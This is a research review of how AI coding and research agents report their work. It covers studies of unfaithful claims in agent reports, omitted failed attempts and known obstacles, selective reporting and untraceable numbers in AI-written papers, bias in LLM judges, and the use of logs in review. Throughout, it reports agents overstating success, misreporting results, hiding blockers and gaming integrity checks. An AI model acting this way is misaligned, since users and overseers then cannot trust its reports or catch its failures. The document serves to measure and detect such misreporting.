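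Most of these are false statements. A paper can fail for claiming ten training runs when the agent did nine. The table has no separate row for a paper that leaves out nine failed methods, so that omission might count as a misleading comparison or not count at all.

The pass rate also depends heavily on the rule that a paper fails if it fails any single item. If Lee and colleagues had required only 90% of the items, 31 submissions would have passed instead of 21. The same three agents wrote all 31, so the strict rule doesn't fully explain the gap between them and the other six.

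A separate check covered the supporting records that the instructions required with each paper, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation, a training log for each run, or a record of attempted work. These records were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions. The figure combines every kind of record, so the number of submissions that lacked a record of attempts is unknown. Still, agents often failed to provide adequate records even when told to.

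Lee and colleagues also read the trajectories of 64 submissions to find out why agents fell short. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. One agent, Claude Fable 5, planned to test four families of functions at two settings each, but its script for launching experiments included them at only one setting. It then wrote a checking program that took the list of experiments from the same script. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although the agent had never started four of the runs it had planned.

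This kind of mistake could affect any attempt record that software builds from the runs it launches. Such a record can list every run and still omit planned experiments that the agent never began. To find those experiments, somebody has to compare the record with the original plan.

The 64 trajectories include 34 cases of what Lee and colleagues call insufficient backtracking, in which an agent noticed an unmet requirement but did not go back and fix it. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat an older one on part of the data but did worse when fitted to the full dataset. After many attempts to improve it, the agent acknowledged that the method had also missed its efficiency target and performed worse on three other materials. It then based the paper on these results and reported the limitations.

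This counts as a failure on the benchmark because the scientist had asked for a method that worked, but it is the kind of reporting that notebook rules call for.

*How Far Are We From True Auto Research?* also found that honesty varies between agents. It compared three of them across 13 areas of computer science, with reviewers who saw the code as well as the papers. The project's summary rates OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, highest for integrity but lower for novelty. About 87% of its papers were empirical studies, whereas 79% of the papers from Kimi Code, the coding agent for the Kimi models, presented new methods. An agent that has promised a new method may be under more pressure to show that it works, but three agents are too few to test this.

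### Real results from the wrong run

The benchmark's files are public, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues could examine why papers failed, starting with the judge's verdicts on individual items. Of 2,376 integrity items, 469 failed. Items on whether the code matched the paper failed in 52% of the cases where the judge assessed them, and items on whether numbers could be traced failed in 38%. Items on fixed values disguised as results failed in only 1%.

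Items on selective reporting failed in 5% of cases. Agents may have reported selectively more often than that, because the judge worked from the files in the agent's folder. It could miss a discarded experiment if the agent had overwritten the results, or find an old result file and not realise that it came from a competing method. Nearly all the submissions had some records missing, which made selective reporting harder to find.

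Alfaqeeh and colleagues then took 256 numbers from 18 submissions and looked for each one in the agent's files. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and they could not find the last six.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were real numbers in the wrong place. Easily traceable numbers were more common in the sample than in a typical paper, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. Agents did not necessarily invent the six missing numbers, since they may have calculated them while writing and never saved them.

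The mistakes took several forms:

- One paper reported the spread of the errors in an unrelated run as the error of its proposed method.
- Another gave the new method a score that belonged to the older method it was meant to beat.
- A third reported the result of one training run as the average of three.
- In a fourth, a supposed measure of extra computing steps matched only a line in a log that gave a running time of 1.57 seconds.

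Such errors are easy to make when the agent has no list of its runs. Suppose an agent compares two methods on three datasets and trains each method three times per dataset, from different random starting points (seeds). That is 18 runs, and if each run's file has an average, a spread and a best value, the agent has 54 similar numbers to choose from. It may also have older files from versions that it later corrected. If compaction has removed the details from its context, the agent has to work out from the file names what each number measures.

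With an attempt record, the agent could look up the row for a given method, dataset and seed, and see whether a later run had replaced it. A reader could check a claimed average by counting the rows. The record would also show when a paper had presented one run as the average of three, which both reports a false number and omits the other two runs. If the agent picked the best of the three, even by accident, the effect is the same as selective reporting.

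Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that software insert numbers into the paper directly from clearly labelled result files, so that the agent doesn't have to retype them. This would prevent many wrong numbers but not omissions, because the software could accurately insert the best of 20 scores while the paper left out the other 19.

They also wrote a program to trace numbers automatically. It first finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number. This step is not enough by itself, because it accepted about nine in ten of the unsupported numbers in the labelled samples. For example, one paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

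The program therefore compares the words around the number in the paper, C, with the labels attached to the entry in the file, E:

score = |C ∩ E| ÷ (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator is the number of words that C and E share, and |C ∪ E| is the number of different words they contain between them. If C has six words, E has five and they share three, there are eight different words and the score is 3 ÷ (√8 × √6), or about 0.43. The program then repeats the search with up to ten false numbers that differ slightly from the reported one. It certifies the reported number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every false number.

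In the labelled samples, human annotators agreed with the program on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But most of the numbers it did not certify were traceable too, so the lack of certification is not evidence of an error. Across 99 submissions, the program certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 8 to 17% for each of the other seven agents.

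Claude Opus 5.5 was among those seven, with 14%, although the judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge checked only a few main results in each paper, and that Claude Opus 5.5 reported those correctly. They did not label enough of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers to test this hypothesis. If they are right, an agent can pass an integrity check by reporting a few main results accurately, even if the rest of its paper is hard to trace.

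Submissions that passed the integrity check took a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 9.2 hours for those that failed. This association disappeared when Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared runs by the same agent and allowed for differences between tasks. The slower agents tended to be the less accurate ones. Running time is only a rough guide to the number of attempts, so having many failed runs could still lead to worse papers by leaving more files to confuse.

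### Why a second judge passed twice as many papers

GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and wrote more of the passing ones than any other agent, so it may have favoured its own work. To test how much the results depended on the judge, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and questions. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them on integrity, compared with six for GPT-6 Astra. The two judges disagreed on eight papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed seven of those.

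The strict pass rule explains much of the difference. Each paper had about 18 integrity items, and failing one meant failing the paper. If a judge fails each item 10% of the time, independently of the others, a paper's chance of passing all 18 is 0.9¹⁸, or 15%. If a slightly more lenient judge fails each item 5% of the time, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁸, or 40%. Real failures cluster in particular papers, so these exact figures don't apply, but a small difference on individual items can easily double the number of passes.

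The actual difference was 5.4 percentage points. The first judge failed about 16% of the items in an average paper, and the second about 11%. Each judge usually gave the same answers when it graded a paper again, so the difference came mainly from disagreement about what counted as a failure, not from random variation. Nobody has reviewed the 438 items on which the judges disagreed, so it is unclear which was more accurate.

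Both judges found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in papers by agents with open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The ranking of these groups therefore doesn't depend on having an OpenAI model as the judge. The second judge, an Anthropic model, was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with 30 papers this could have been chance. The judges also ran in different software and had different access to files, and either difference could have affected their answers.

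The figure of 21 out of 135 is therefore not a stable measure of honesty in AI-written papers. A judge that looked for omissions would probably be even less consistent, because it would have to decide which missing attempts mattered as well as whether a statement was true.

### Counting attempts instead of papers

None of the percentages from these experiments measures the share of material attempts that agents disclosed. Luo and colleagues counted runs with substitute data and choices between experiments. Lee and colleagues counted papers, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted numbers within papers. InnovationEval comes closest, because its evaluator compared the agents' submissions with their transcripts. But Alfaqeeh and colleagues list its unit as the whole submission, so its result shows that agents failed to disclose their selection properly without showing what share of their runs they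 left out.

A researcher could calculate the rate from the public *Into the Unknown* files, which include each agent's working folder and, for some agents, the full trajectory. The researcher would need to define what counts as one attempt and mark the material attempts in each trajectory before looking for them in the paper. A second person should repeat the marking on a sample, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues' second annotator did for the numbers.

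The rule could not rely on the steps the software records. Lee and colleagues found a median of 4,409 steps in Kimi K3's runs and 261 in DeepSeek V4 Pro's, although DeepSeek's runs took longer. The two harnesses divide the work into steps of different sizes, so a rate per step would make the agents look different even if they had disclosed the same failures. Counting each combination of method, dataset and settings would be slower, but the results would be comparable across agents. The papers that passed the selective-reporting items would be a good place to start, because any omissions in them are ones the judge missed.

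## What coding agents leave out of their work reports

Some programmers publish the logs of their sessions with coding agents, so researchers can compare the agents' reports with records from real projects as well as benchmark tasks.

### False claims in 435 reports

Yang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They drew 500 sessions at random from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues built from logs that developers had agreed to share. They looked for one complete report in each session, but 33 sessions had none. They also excluded 16 reports that fell outside the study's scope and 16 whose scope they could not settle, which left 435 reports.

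One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool output before it, and a second checked the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted or went beyond the records, but not just because a test was missing. They left a claim unresolved when they lacked the evidence to judge it.

They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%). Of those 162, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. In a random sample of this size, chance could move the percentage by about 4.5 points either way. The true share may also be higher, because a report counted as clean if its only doubtful claims were unresolved.

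The sessions come from public repositories, so they may not resemble work inside companies. The collection may also be missing failed work, because developers share logs by committing them, and a developer who throws away a session's output may never commit its log. A study of omitted failures that used this collection could therefore miss some of them.

Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 unfaithful claims by type. These came from cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error, not from the random sample.

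| Type of claim | Claims | Share of the 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | An agent reported all changes in place, but the page's own add and edit controls still lacked the new dropdown |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | An agent gave an unproven cause for silent audio as a fact |
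| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that had merged before the fix existed |

(Some claims belong to more than one type, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

One agent overstated its success in updating a contributor's pull request. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request was linked to a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to the main repository. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent then tried pushing under the expected branch name, which changed nothing, before it discovered that it was pushing to the wrong repository.

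In one case of misattributed evidence, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check had succeeded, but on the previous version, which was still running, and the new build had not started.

An attempt record would probably not have prevented either error, because each agent would have logged the step as a success. The silent audio case is closer to a failed attempt. An agent had routed sound through a browser function, and users heard nothing. The agent reported as fact that the function produces a stream with no audio data. It had observed nothing that singled out that function, which an earlier assessment had suggested only as a possible cause. The report disclosed the failure, but a successor who believes the explanation will avoid a function that may work. Unsupported explanations like this one, whether or not they concerned a failed approach,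 made up 25 of the 339 claims.

### Why a check for false claims misses omissions

Yang and colleagues divide their four types into eleven subtypes, and none covers an attempt that the agent left out of its report. Their cases were unlikely to reveal such an omission, because each began with a user who doubted something in the report. A user who reads only that search is faster and the tests pass has no reason to ask about a cache that the report doesn't mention.

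The same selection affects the measurements of the time and effort lost. After a challenge, the median case took three user messages and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time to deal with. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. An omission can waste just as much time without producing any messages to count.

Their automatic checker, FaithDetector, also starts from the claims in the report. In a test on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, it found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. GPT-6 Astra, the model FaithDetector uses, found 60% when the researchers simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. Even a perfect version of FaithDetector would miss an approach that the agent never mentioned.

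Training agents on such a check alone could make omissions more common. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims "favors omission". In one of their cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one place it had added only the supporting import. An accurate correction would keep the other six places and flag the unfinished one. Deleting the whole sentence would also remove the false claim, but the reader would not learn about the completed work or the unfinished place.

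One proposed test of an evaluation uses three reports of identical work: one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. All three should get the same score for the task but different scores for reporting. A fourth report could be accurate in every line but omit the failed attempts. If it scored as well as the accurate report, the evaluation would give agents no reason to disclose failures.

### What developers object to

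Yang and colleagues found their cases by reviewing 1,221 episodes that *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. That study covers 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from SWE-chat. The rest are chat histories that programmers saved in public repositories with a tool called SpecStory.

The language model GPT-5.4 read each session and picked out episodes where the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. It then checked each episode against the quoted evidence and discarded nearly half, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

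In 22.58% of the episodes in which developers objected, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming that something was finished or working when it was not. This figure cannot be compared with the 37.24% of reports in the random sample, because the latter also counts false claims that no developer noticed.

Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting's share of episodes grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but this is weak evidence that agents' reports are getting worse. The number of episodes per user message fell over the same period, so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean more false reports. Command-line sessions also became more common in the later months, and misreporting made up 26.66% of episodes in those sessions, compared with 20.36% in code editors. Within each type of session, the rise was not statistically significant.

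The study excludes problems that never came up in conversation, such as when a developer quietly rewrote the agent's code. Tang and colleagues note that this undercounts some problems more than others, because developers complain when an agent violates an instruction but may simply fix a small bug themselves. Omitted attempts are probably among the most undercounted, since developers often don't know that the agent left them out.

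### Pull request descriptions that do not match the code

Researchers can avoid relying on complaints by comparing an agent's description with the code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, did this for 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They scored each one with a formula:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

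The scope term measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The file-type term measures whether the kinds of file it mentions match those that changed, and the last term measures whether its wording suits the type of task. The 406 pull requests (1.7%) that scored below 0.61 counted as highly inconsistent. The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

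The score is a rough measure. When Gong and colleagues compared it with their own labels for 600 pull requests, it found only 55% of the clearly mismatched ones, and a quarter of those it flagged were flagged wrongly. It also detects much cruder errors than a claim-by-claim reading of the log does, which helps explain why 1.7% is so far below 37.24%. *SWE-chat* users and the owners of these repositories may also have used agents differently.

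Gong and colleagues then classified 432 partly or clearly mismatched pull requests by hand. In 45.4% of them, the agent described changes that were absent from the code. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it wrote only placeholder or generic text. These percentages apply to the mismatched pull requests, not to all 23,247, and the researchers had selected the mismatched ones partly for their low scores.

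Some of the changes that agents describe but don't make may be traces of abandoned work. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check first that the diff is not empty, and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". An agent that described its plan and then failed to carry it out would leave such a pull request. Copilot's figures fit this explanation, since reviewers accepted only 3.4% of its highly inconsistent pull requests, compared with 59.4% of its others.

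The 22.0%, about 95 pull requests, come closer to omission. But unlike the failed cache, the changes missing from their descriptions are in the diff, so a reviewer can find them by reading the code. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were generally consistent with their edits, but it too compared the descriptions with the final code and not with everything the agent tried.

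Measures of this kind could penalise disclosure. Suppose the abandoned cache had needed a configuration file, and the agent's description mentioned it. The diff contains no configuration file, so the file-type term would fall. If it fell from 1 to 0.5, the overall score would drop by 0.2, which could push an honest description below the threshold. A tool that flags described changes missing from the diff would have to distinguish them from changes the agent says it tried and removed.

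### Silence about known obstacles

OpenAI has tested more directly for omission. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists the same finding among the highlights of the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. The wording there is "known obstacles", so the agent did not wrongly believe that it had succeeded.

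OpenAI's names for its tests suggest that it regards such omissions as possible deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called Blocker Deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) lists a test with the same name, along with one called Broken Search Tool. A month earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) listed the search tool test and one called Coding Deception under the heading "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users". An agent might also leave out an obstacle to keep its report short, though, and the name of a test doesn't establish the reason.

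The New Stack, a technology publication, reported in a headline that GPT-6.2 Astra was "twice as likely to hide coding failures". Owen (2026) points out in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* that the headline does not identify what Astra is being compared with. The starting rate also matters, because a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 30% to 60% are both doublings, but only the second would greatly change how far a user could rely on a report.

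OpenAI also added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions. An instruction to mention obstacles can't restore information that the agent has lost, so lost memory probably doesn't explain most of the omissions that the instructions removed. It could still explain them if the instructions also led the agent to keep better notes during the work. A company that runs the same models in its own harness may need to add similar instructions.

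A disclosure rate is much easier to measure in tests with a known obstacle, because nobody has to search the log for attempts or decide how to group them. For example, a developer can delete a file that the task requires. The developer then knows before the run that the agent will meet this obstacle and should tell the user about it. If every run has one such obstacle, the disclosure rate for that obstacle is the share of reports that mention it.

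But a missing file is still missing when the agent writes its report, and the result may depend on it, whereas the agent has already replaced the failed cache with something that works. So an agent could report every unresolved obstacle without mentioning the approaches it abandoned.

A developer could test whether an agent reports abandoned approaches by planting a dead end in the code, such as a half-built cache that looks worth finishing but will always fail one of the tests. The developer would then take the runs in which the agent tried the cache and calculate the disclosure rate, which is the share of those runs whose reports mention the cache. Runs in which the agent ignored the cache would not count, because there would be nothing to disclose.

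### Replaying edits to find the ones an agent undid

In real sessions nobody plants the failures, so researchers have to find them in the log. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) presents a method that could do much of this, although its purpose was to identify unnecessary parts of a finished patch.

Goel and colleagues' software starts with the original files and applies the agent's recorded edits one at a time, noting which step wrote each line. The final files must match what the agent submitted. The software then removes each block of changed lines separately and reruns the tests to see whether the patch still works without it. They applied the method to 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, 96.7% of the runs replayed exactly.

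The method grades only the blocks in the final patch. To count reverted edits, a researcher would use the same replay but look for the blocks that disappeared along the way. In the search function example, the replay might look like this:

| Step | What the agent does | State of the search file | Lines from this step in the final file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds a 12-line cache | Original plus cache | 0 of 12 |
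| 2 | Runs the tests, and one fails | No change | No edit |
| 3 | Removes the cache | Identical to the original | No lines added |
| 4 | Replaces the loop with six new lines | Original with a new loop | 6 of 6 |

The file after step 3 is identical to S₀, so the agent must have undone all its earlier changes to that file. Software can easily detect an exact match like this. But agents often leave something behind, such as an unused import, and then the software has to compare individual lines. Even if all 12 lines were gone, the agent might have replaced them with a better cache, so a person or a language model would have to judge whether it had revised the idea or abandoned it.

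Agents add print statements and write temporary scripts to find out what a program is doing, then remove them. These edits are not failed attempts, but a count of every undone edit would probably include many of them. Goel and colleagues found that scratch scripts and debug prints almost never survive, and that only 154 of the 3,987 unnecessary code blocks in the SWE-bench Verified patches came from debugging steps.

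A few fixed rules and a language model separated debugging steps from the rest. When a second model relabelled 10,000 steps, its labels matched the first model's on this distinction 89.1% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because most steps may fall into one group. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.55. Researchers who use such labels to filter undone edits should check a sample by hand.

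The way an agent undoes its work can also bias the count, because Goel and colleagues replayed only the calls to file-editing tools. If an agent adds the cache with the editor and removes it with a version-control command, the replay never removes the cache. The replay's final files then don't match the submitted patch, and the run drops out of the study. This does little harm to a study of surviving edits, but a study of reverted edits would lose runs because the agent had reverted something. If the agent both added and removed the cache with commands, the replay would match the patch but never show the cache. A harness could prevent both problems by saving a copy of the files after every command.

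Even with such copies, the replay would miss approaches that didn't change any files, such as the index the agent considered and rejected, or a setting it tried on the command line. Researchers would have to look for these in the agent's messages and commands.

Estes and colleagues propose software that would extract much of this information from a log. It would number the steps, identify edits, reversals and test runs, and list the discarded edits with the checks that followed them. Each item would quote a numbered step, and a second program would confirm that the step exists and contains the quote. Listing the checks could help a researcher decide which attempts are material, since an edit the agent removed after a failing test is more likely to matter than one it removed at once. The proposal still has to be tested with reviewers.

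Published figures give only a rough idea of how much work agents discard. Tang and colleagues report in *SWE-chat* that just 44% of the code agents wrote survived into final commits. The remaining 56% can include code that a developer rewrote for reasons of taste, so it is not a count of failed attempts. It also depends on the amount of code, so one discarded file of 500 lines counts as much as fifty discarded edits of ten lines. Goel and colleagues describe revisions to a fix as rare on SWE-bench Verified, but they studied only runs that solved the task. Agents may well abandon more approaches in runs that fail or last for days.

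The 435 reports that Yang and colleagues annotated would be a good sample for measuring omissions. Yang and colleagues could not restore the original working environments from the transcripts, so nobody could rerun the tests, but the logs already contain many test results. Where the starting files are available, a researcher could replay the edits to find the attempts, then check whether the report mentions the material ones, as with the research agents' papers. The researcher could also note whether the log supports the agent's stated reason for dropping each approach.

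If the attempts were independent, about 385 of them would be enough to estimate the disclosure rate to within five percentage points. In practice the study would need more, because an agent that leaves out one attempt in a session will probably leave out others. These reports are already labeled for false claims, so the researcher could also check whether the agents that overstated their success were the ones that omitted failures. If the two were unrelated, a reviewer could not use a clean result from a checker such as FaithDetector to judge whether the agent had left out failed attempts.

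## What a reviewer misses without the failed attempts

Two teams, one working with machine-written papers and the other with code, gave some reviewers only the finished work and others the log as well. In both experiments, reviewers found more faults on average when they had the log. It is hard to tell how much of that gain came from the failed attempts, because a log also contains the agent's plans, its assumptions and the results of its successful tests.

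### Auditing papers with and without the logs

The researchers who reversed the test scores of experiments by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 also tested whether an AI auditor could find faults in the two systems' papers. The auditor, a May 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for unsuitable datasets, data leakage (test data getting into the training data), misleading measures, and selective reporting of the experiment with the best test score.

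For each fault, the researchers collected 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, and labelled them by hand. Some faults were rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. To create data leakage, for example, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, then altered the logs to match. The auditor had the task description, the paper and a list of signs to look for, and in one of the two conditions it also had the logs and the code.

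| Fault | Found, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

False alarms are the share of sound projects that the auditor flagged. Overall, the auditor was right 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, hardly better than chance, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code.

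With the logs and code, the auditor found more than twice as many of the projects with selective reporting, while false alarms hardly changed. The paper alone gave it little evidence. A paper can show one sign on the auditor's list, a test score well above the training and validation scores, but the other experiments are usually visible only in the log. A newer model would probably make better use of the logs, but no model given only the paper can see the experiments it leaves out.

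The auditor missed a third of the selective papers even when it had everything. The published instructions for this fault end with a question about data leakage, which looks like a copying mistake. If the researchers used that wording, it may have lowered the auditor's score.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice, because half of the projects in the sample had the fault. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 papers report selectively. With the logs and code, the auditor would flag 67 of those and 243 of the 900 honest ones, so only about one flag in five would be correct. An editor could use the flags to decide which papers to check more closely, but not to reject a paper.

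The researchers recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with AI-generated manuscripts. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, team member Nihar Shah said the faults took "a lot of sleuthing to track down", and the team wants logs that show what an agent tried, what failed and what it reported. NDTV also notes that researchers under pressure to publish may not check every step an agent takes.

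### Reviewing code with the trajectory

In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo and colleagues ran a larger experiment on code. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in GitHub's Copilot, each attempted the 113 programming tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark. This produced 339 implementations, each with its trajectory.

To score a review, the researchers needed a list of the problems it should have found. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each implementation with the benchmark's own solution, which the reviewers never saw, and wrote comments on what was wrong. This gave 882 reference comments. The researchers checked the method on 100 pull requests written by people, where the model compared the first version of the code with the version the project finally accepted. On average, it recovered 81% of the 126 comments human reviewers had made.

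The reviewer was also GPT-5.6 Sol, running in either Codex or Copilot. With three coding agents and two review tools, there were six combinations. The reviewer could always inspect the diff and the rest of the code. A reference comment counted as found if a change that dealt with the reviewer's concern would also largely deal with the reference comment. For each combination, the researchers calculated

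recall = reference comments found ÷ all reference comments

and then averaged the six results. They compared a review of the diff alone with five ways of using the trajectory:

| What the reviewer had | Mean recall, all comments | Mean recall, comments that explained a failed task |
|---|---|---|
| The diff only | 23.03% | 22.90% |
| The full trajectory, with no further guidance | 25.87% | Not reported |
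| The full trajectory, used after a first look at the code to challenge that assessment | 27.08% | 32.49% |
| The full trajectory, from which it first picked out useful evidence | 27.83% | 31.65% |
| The user's and agent's messages, without tool calls or their output | 29.03% | 30.81% |
| The full trajectory, from which it first made a map of questions | 30.35% | 40.40% |

The reviewer made the map before looking at the code. Each main question cited a step in the log and named a place in the code, a case that might break it, and a short test of that case. A typical map had eight questions, and almost all cited something in the log beyond the user's request.

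The last column covers 51 reference comments that explained why an implementation failed the benchmark's official tests. The map helped most with these, but they were divided among three coding agents, so a few extra matches could raise the figure by several points.

The reviewers with a map wrote only slightly more comments than those who had only the diff (1,994 compared with 1,945 across the six combinations), so they didn't find more simply by writing more. Luo and colleagues did not measure how many comments were wrong. They argue that counting unmatched comments as errors would be misleading, because a comment with no match in the reference list may still be valid. The results therefore don't show whether the trajectory also led to more false alarms.

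A typical review with the map cost between $1.13 and $2.06, depending on the combination, compared with $0.36 to $0.56 for the diff alone. The reviewer also ran up to ten targeted checks and made a separate pass through the code, so some of the gain may come from this extra work. Reviews with the messages cost only $0.45 to $0.60, so extra work explains less of their gain.

Reviewers with the map also missed some problems that reviewers without it had found. When the reviewer in Codex examined GPT-5.5's code, it found 99 of the reference comments from the diff alone. With the map it found 129, but it missed 28 of the original 99. Two reviews of the same code will differ somewhat by chance, but a list of questions may also draw attention away from problems not on it.

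### Why the full log helped so little

Giving the reviewer the full trajectory raised mean recall by less than three points. One likely reason is that the reviewer had to open the trajectory with a tool and saw only about 10% of the text. A failed attempt in the other 90% could not have influenced the review.

The messages were easier to use because they left out the long command output. The map solved the same problem by making the reviewer look for evidence in the log before turning to the code.

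With the full trajectory, recall rose in four of the six combinations and fell slightly in the two where GPT-5.6 Sol had written the code. The reviewer in Codex found 28 of 185 reference comments instead of 30, and the reviewer in Copilot found 30 instead of 31. Luo and colleagues repeated one of the other combinations three times, and recall from the diff alone varied between 26.20% and 28.45%. Differences of one or two comments are therefore not evidence that the trajectory lowered recall.

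They do suggest that the full log helped less with GPT-5.6 Sol's code. The same model reviewed that code, so it may have shared the assumptions in the log and not questioned them. By contrast, GPT-5.5 wrote the code in the combination that the researchers repeated, and the full log helped in all three rounds. Mean recall was 34.74%, compared with 27.14% for the diff alone.

### A failed test that pointed to a remaining bug

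One of the tasks shows how a failed attempt can help a reviewer even after the agent has fixed it. The agent was working on FastAPI, a Python library for building web services. Developers group a service's addresses into routers and can place one router inside another. The agent had to add settings that control automatic replies to HEAD and OPTIONS requests. Each setting can be on, off or unspecified, and an inner router that leaves it unspecified should use the outer router's choice.

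One of the agent's tests sent an OPTIONS request and got a "method not allowed" error because the code gave precedence to the wrong setting. The agent corrected the precedence rule, and all 11 tests in the set passed. A report stating only that the tests passed would be true, but its reader would not know that the agent had first got this rule wrong.

The reviewer's map cited the correction and asked whether the rule still worked when a router was nested or used more than once. It pointed to the function that copies an inner router's addresses into an outer one. The reviewer then ran a simple test with three levels, leaving the setting unspecified until the last step:

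| Step | Setting chosen at this step | Value the code stored | Value it should have stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer creates the inner router | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| The code copies it into a middle router | Unspecified | Off | Unspecified |
| The code copies the result into the outer router | On | Off | On |

The OPTIONS request failed with the same error as before. When the code made the first copy and found no setting, it stored "off". When it made the second copy, it treated that "off" as the developer's choice, which overrode the "on" from the outer router. The agent's repair had fixed the case in its test but not this one.

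A test that failed and later passed is a useful lead because it marks a part of the task that the agent found difficult, and the agent may have stopped as soon as that test passed. Still, the line that turned "unspecified" into "off" was in the diff, so a careful reviewer could have found the bug without the log. One case can't show how often reviewers with only the diff would miss it.

In the other case that Luo and colleagues describe in detail, the reviewer found a bug by checking a claim in one of the agent's messages. The agent was extending cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects, and wrote that its new conversion method would still use any custom conversion functions that developers had registered. The reviewer registered a function that always returned 999, but the new method returned 1, so it had ignored the function. The reviewer would still have had that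 message if every failed attempt had been deleted from the log.

### Separating failed attempts from the rest of the log

Neither experiment compared a complete log with one that lacked only the failed attempts. In the study of papers, the auditor received the logs and code together. The other experiments and their scores were probably the useful evidence for detecting selective reporting, but the code of a single experiment could have been enough to detect data leakage.

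In the code review experiment, the reviewers with only the diff also received no separate task description, whereas the trajectory and the messages both begin with the user's request. A reviewer who doesn't know what the user asked for will find it hard to notice that the diff is missing part of it. Some of the gain may therefore come from the request and not from the record of the work.

The messages-only condition hints at the value of tool output. It removed the output of every failing test but still achieved 6.0 of the 7.3 points that the map gained over the diff alone. However, agents often mention failures in their messages. In the search function example, the agent might write that the cache returns out-of-date results and that it will remove the cache. The messages would then include the failed attempt without the test output, and probably in a more readable form.

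On the comments that explained failed tasks, the messages gained 7.9 points and the map gained 17.5. So tool output may matter more for serious faults, though the map's extra checks could also explain the difference.

To isolate the effect of failed attempts, researchers could give the same reviewer five versions of the record for each implementation:

| Version | User's request and diff | Other steps in the log | Failed attempts |
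|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | No | Yes |
| E | Yes | Some removed at random, to match the length of B | Yes |

The difference between C and B is what the failed attempts add to the rest of the log, and the difference between D and A is what they add by themselves. Version E is needed because shorter records seem to be easier to use. If reviewers did better with B than with C, the reason might be that the failed attempts in C misled them, or that B gave them less to read. Comparing B with E, which are equally long, would help to separate these explanations.

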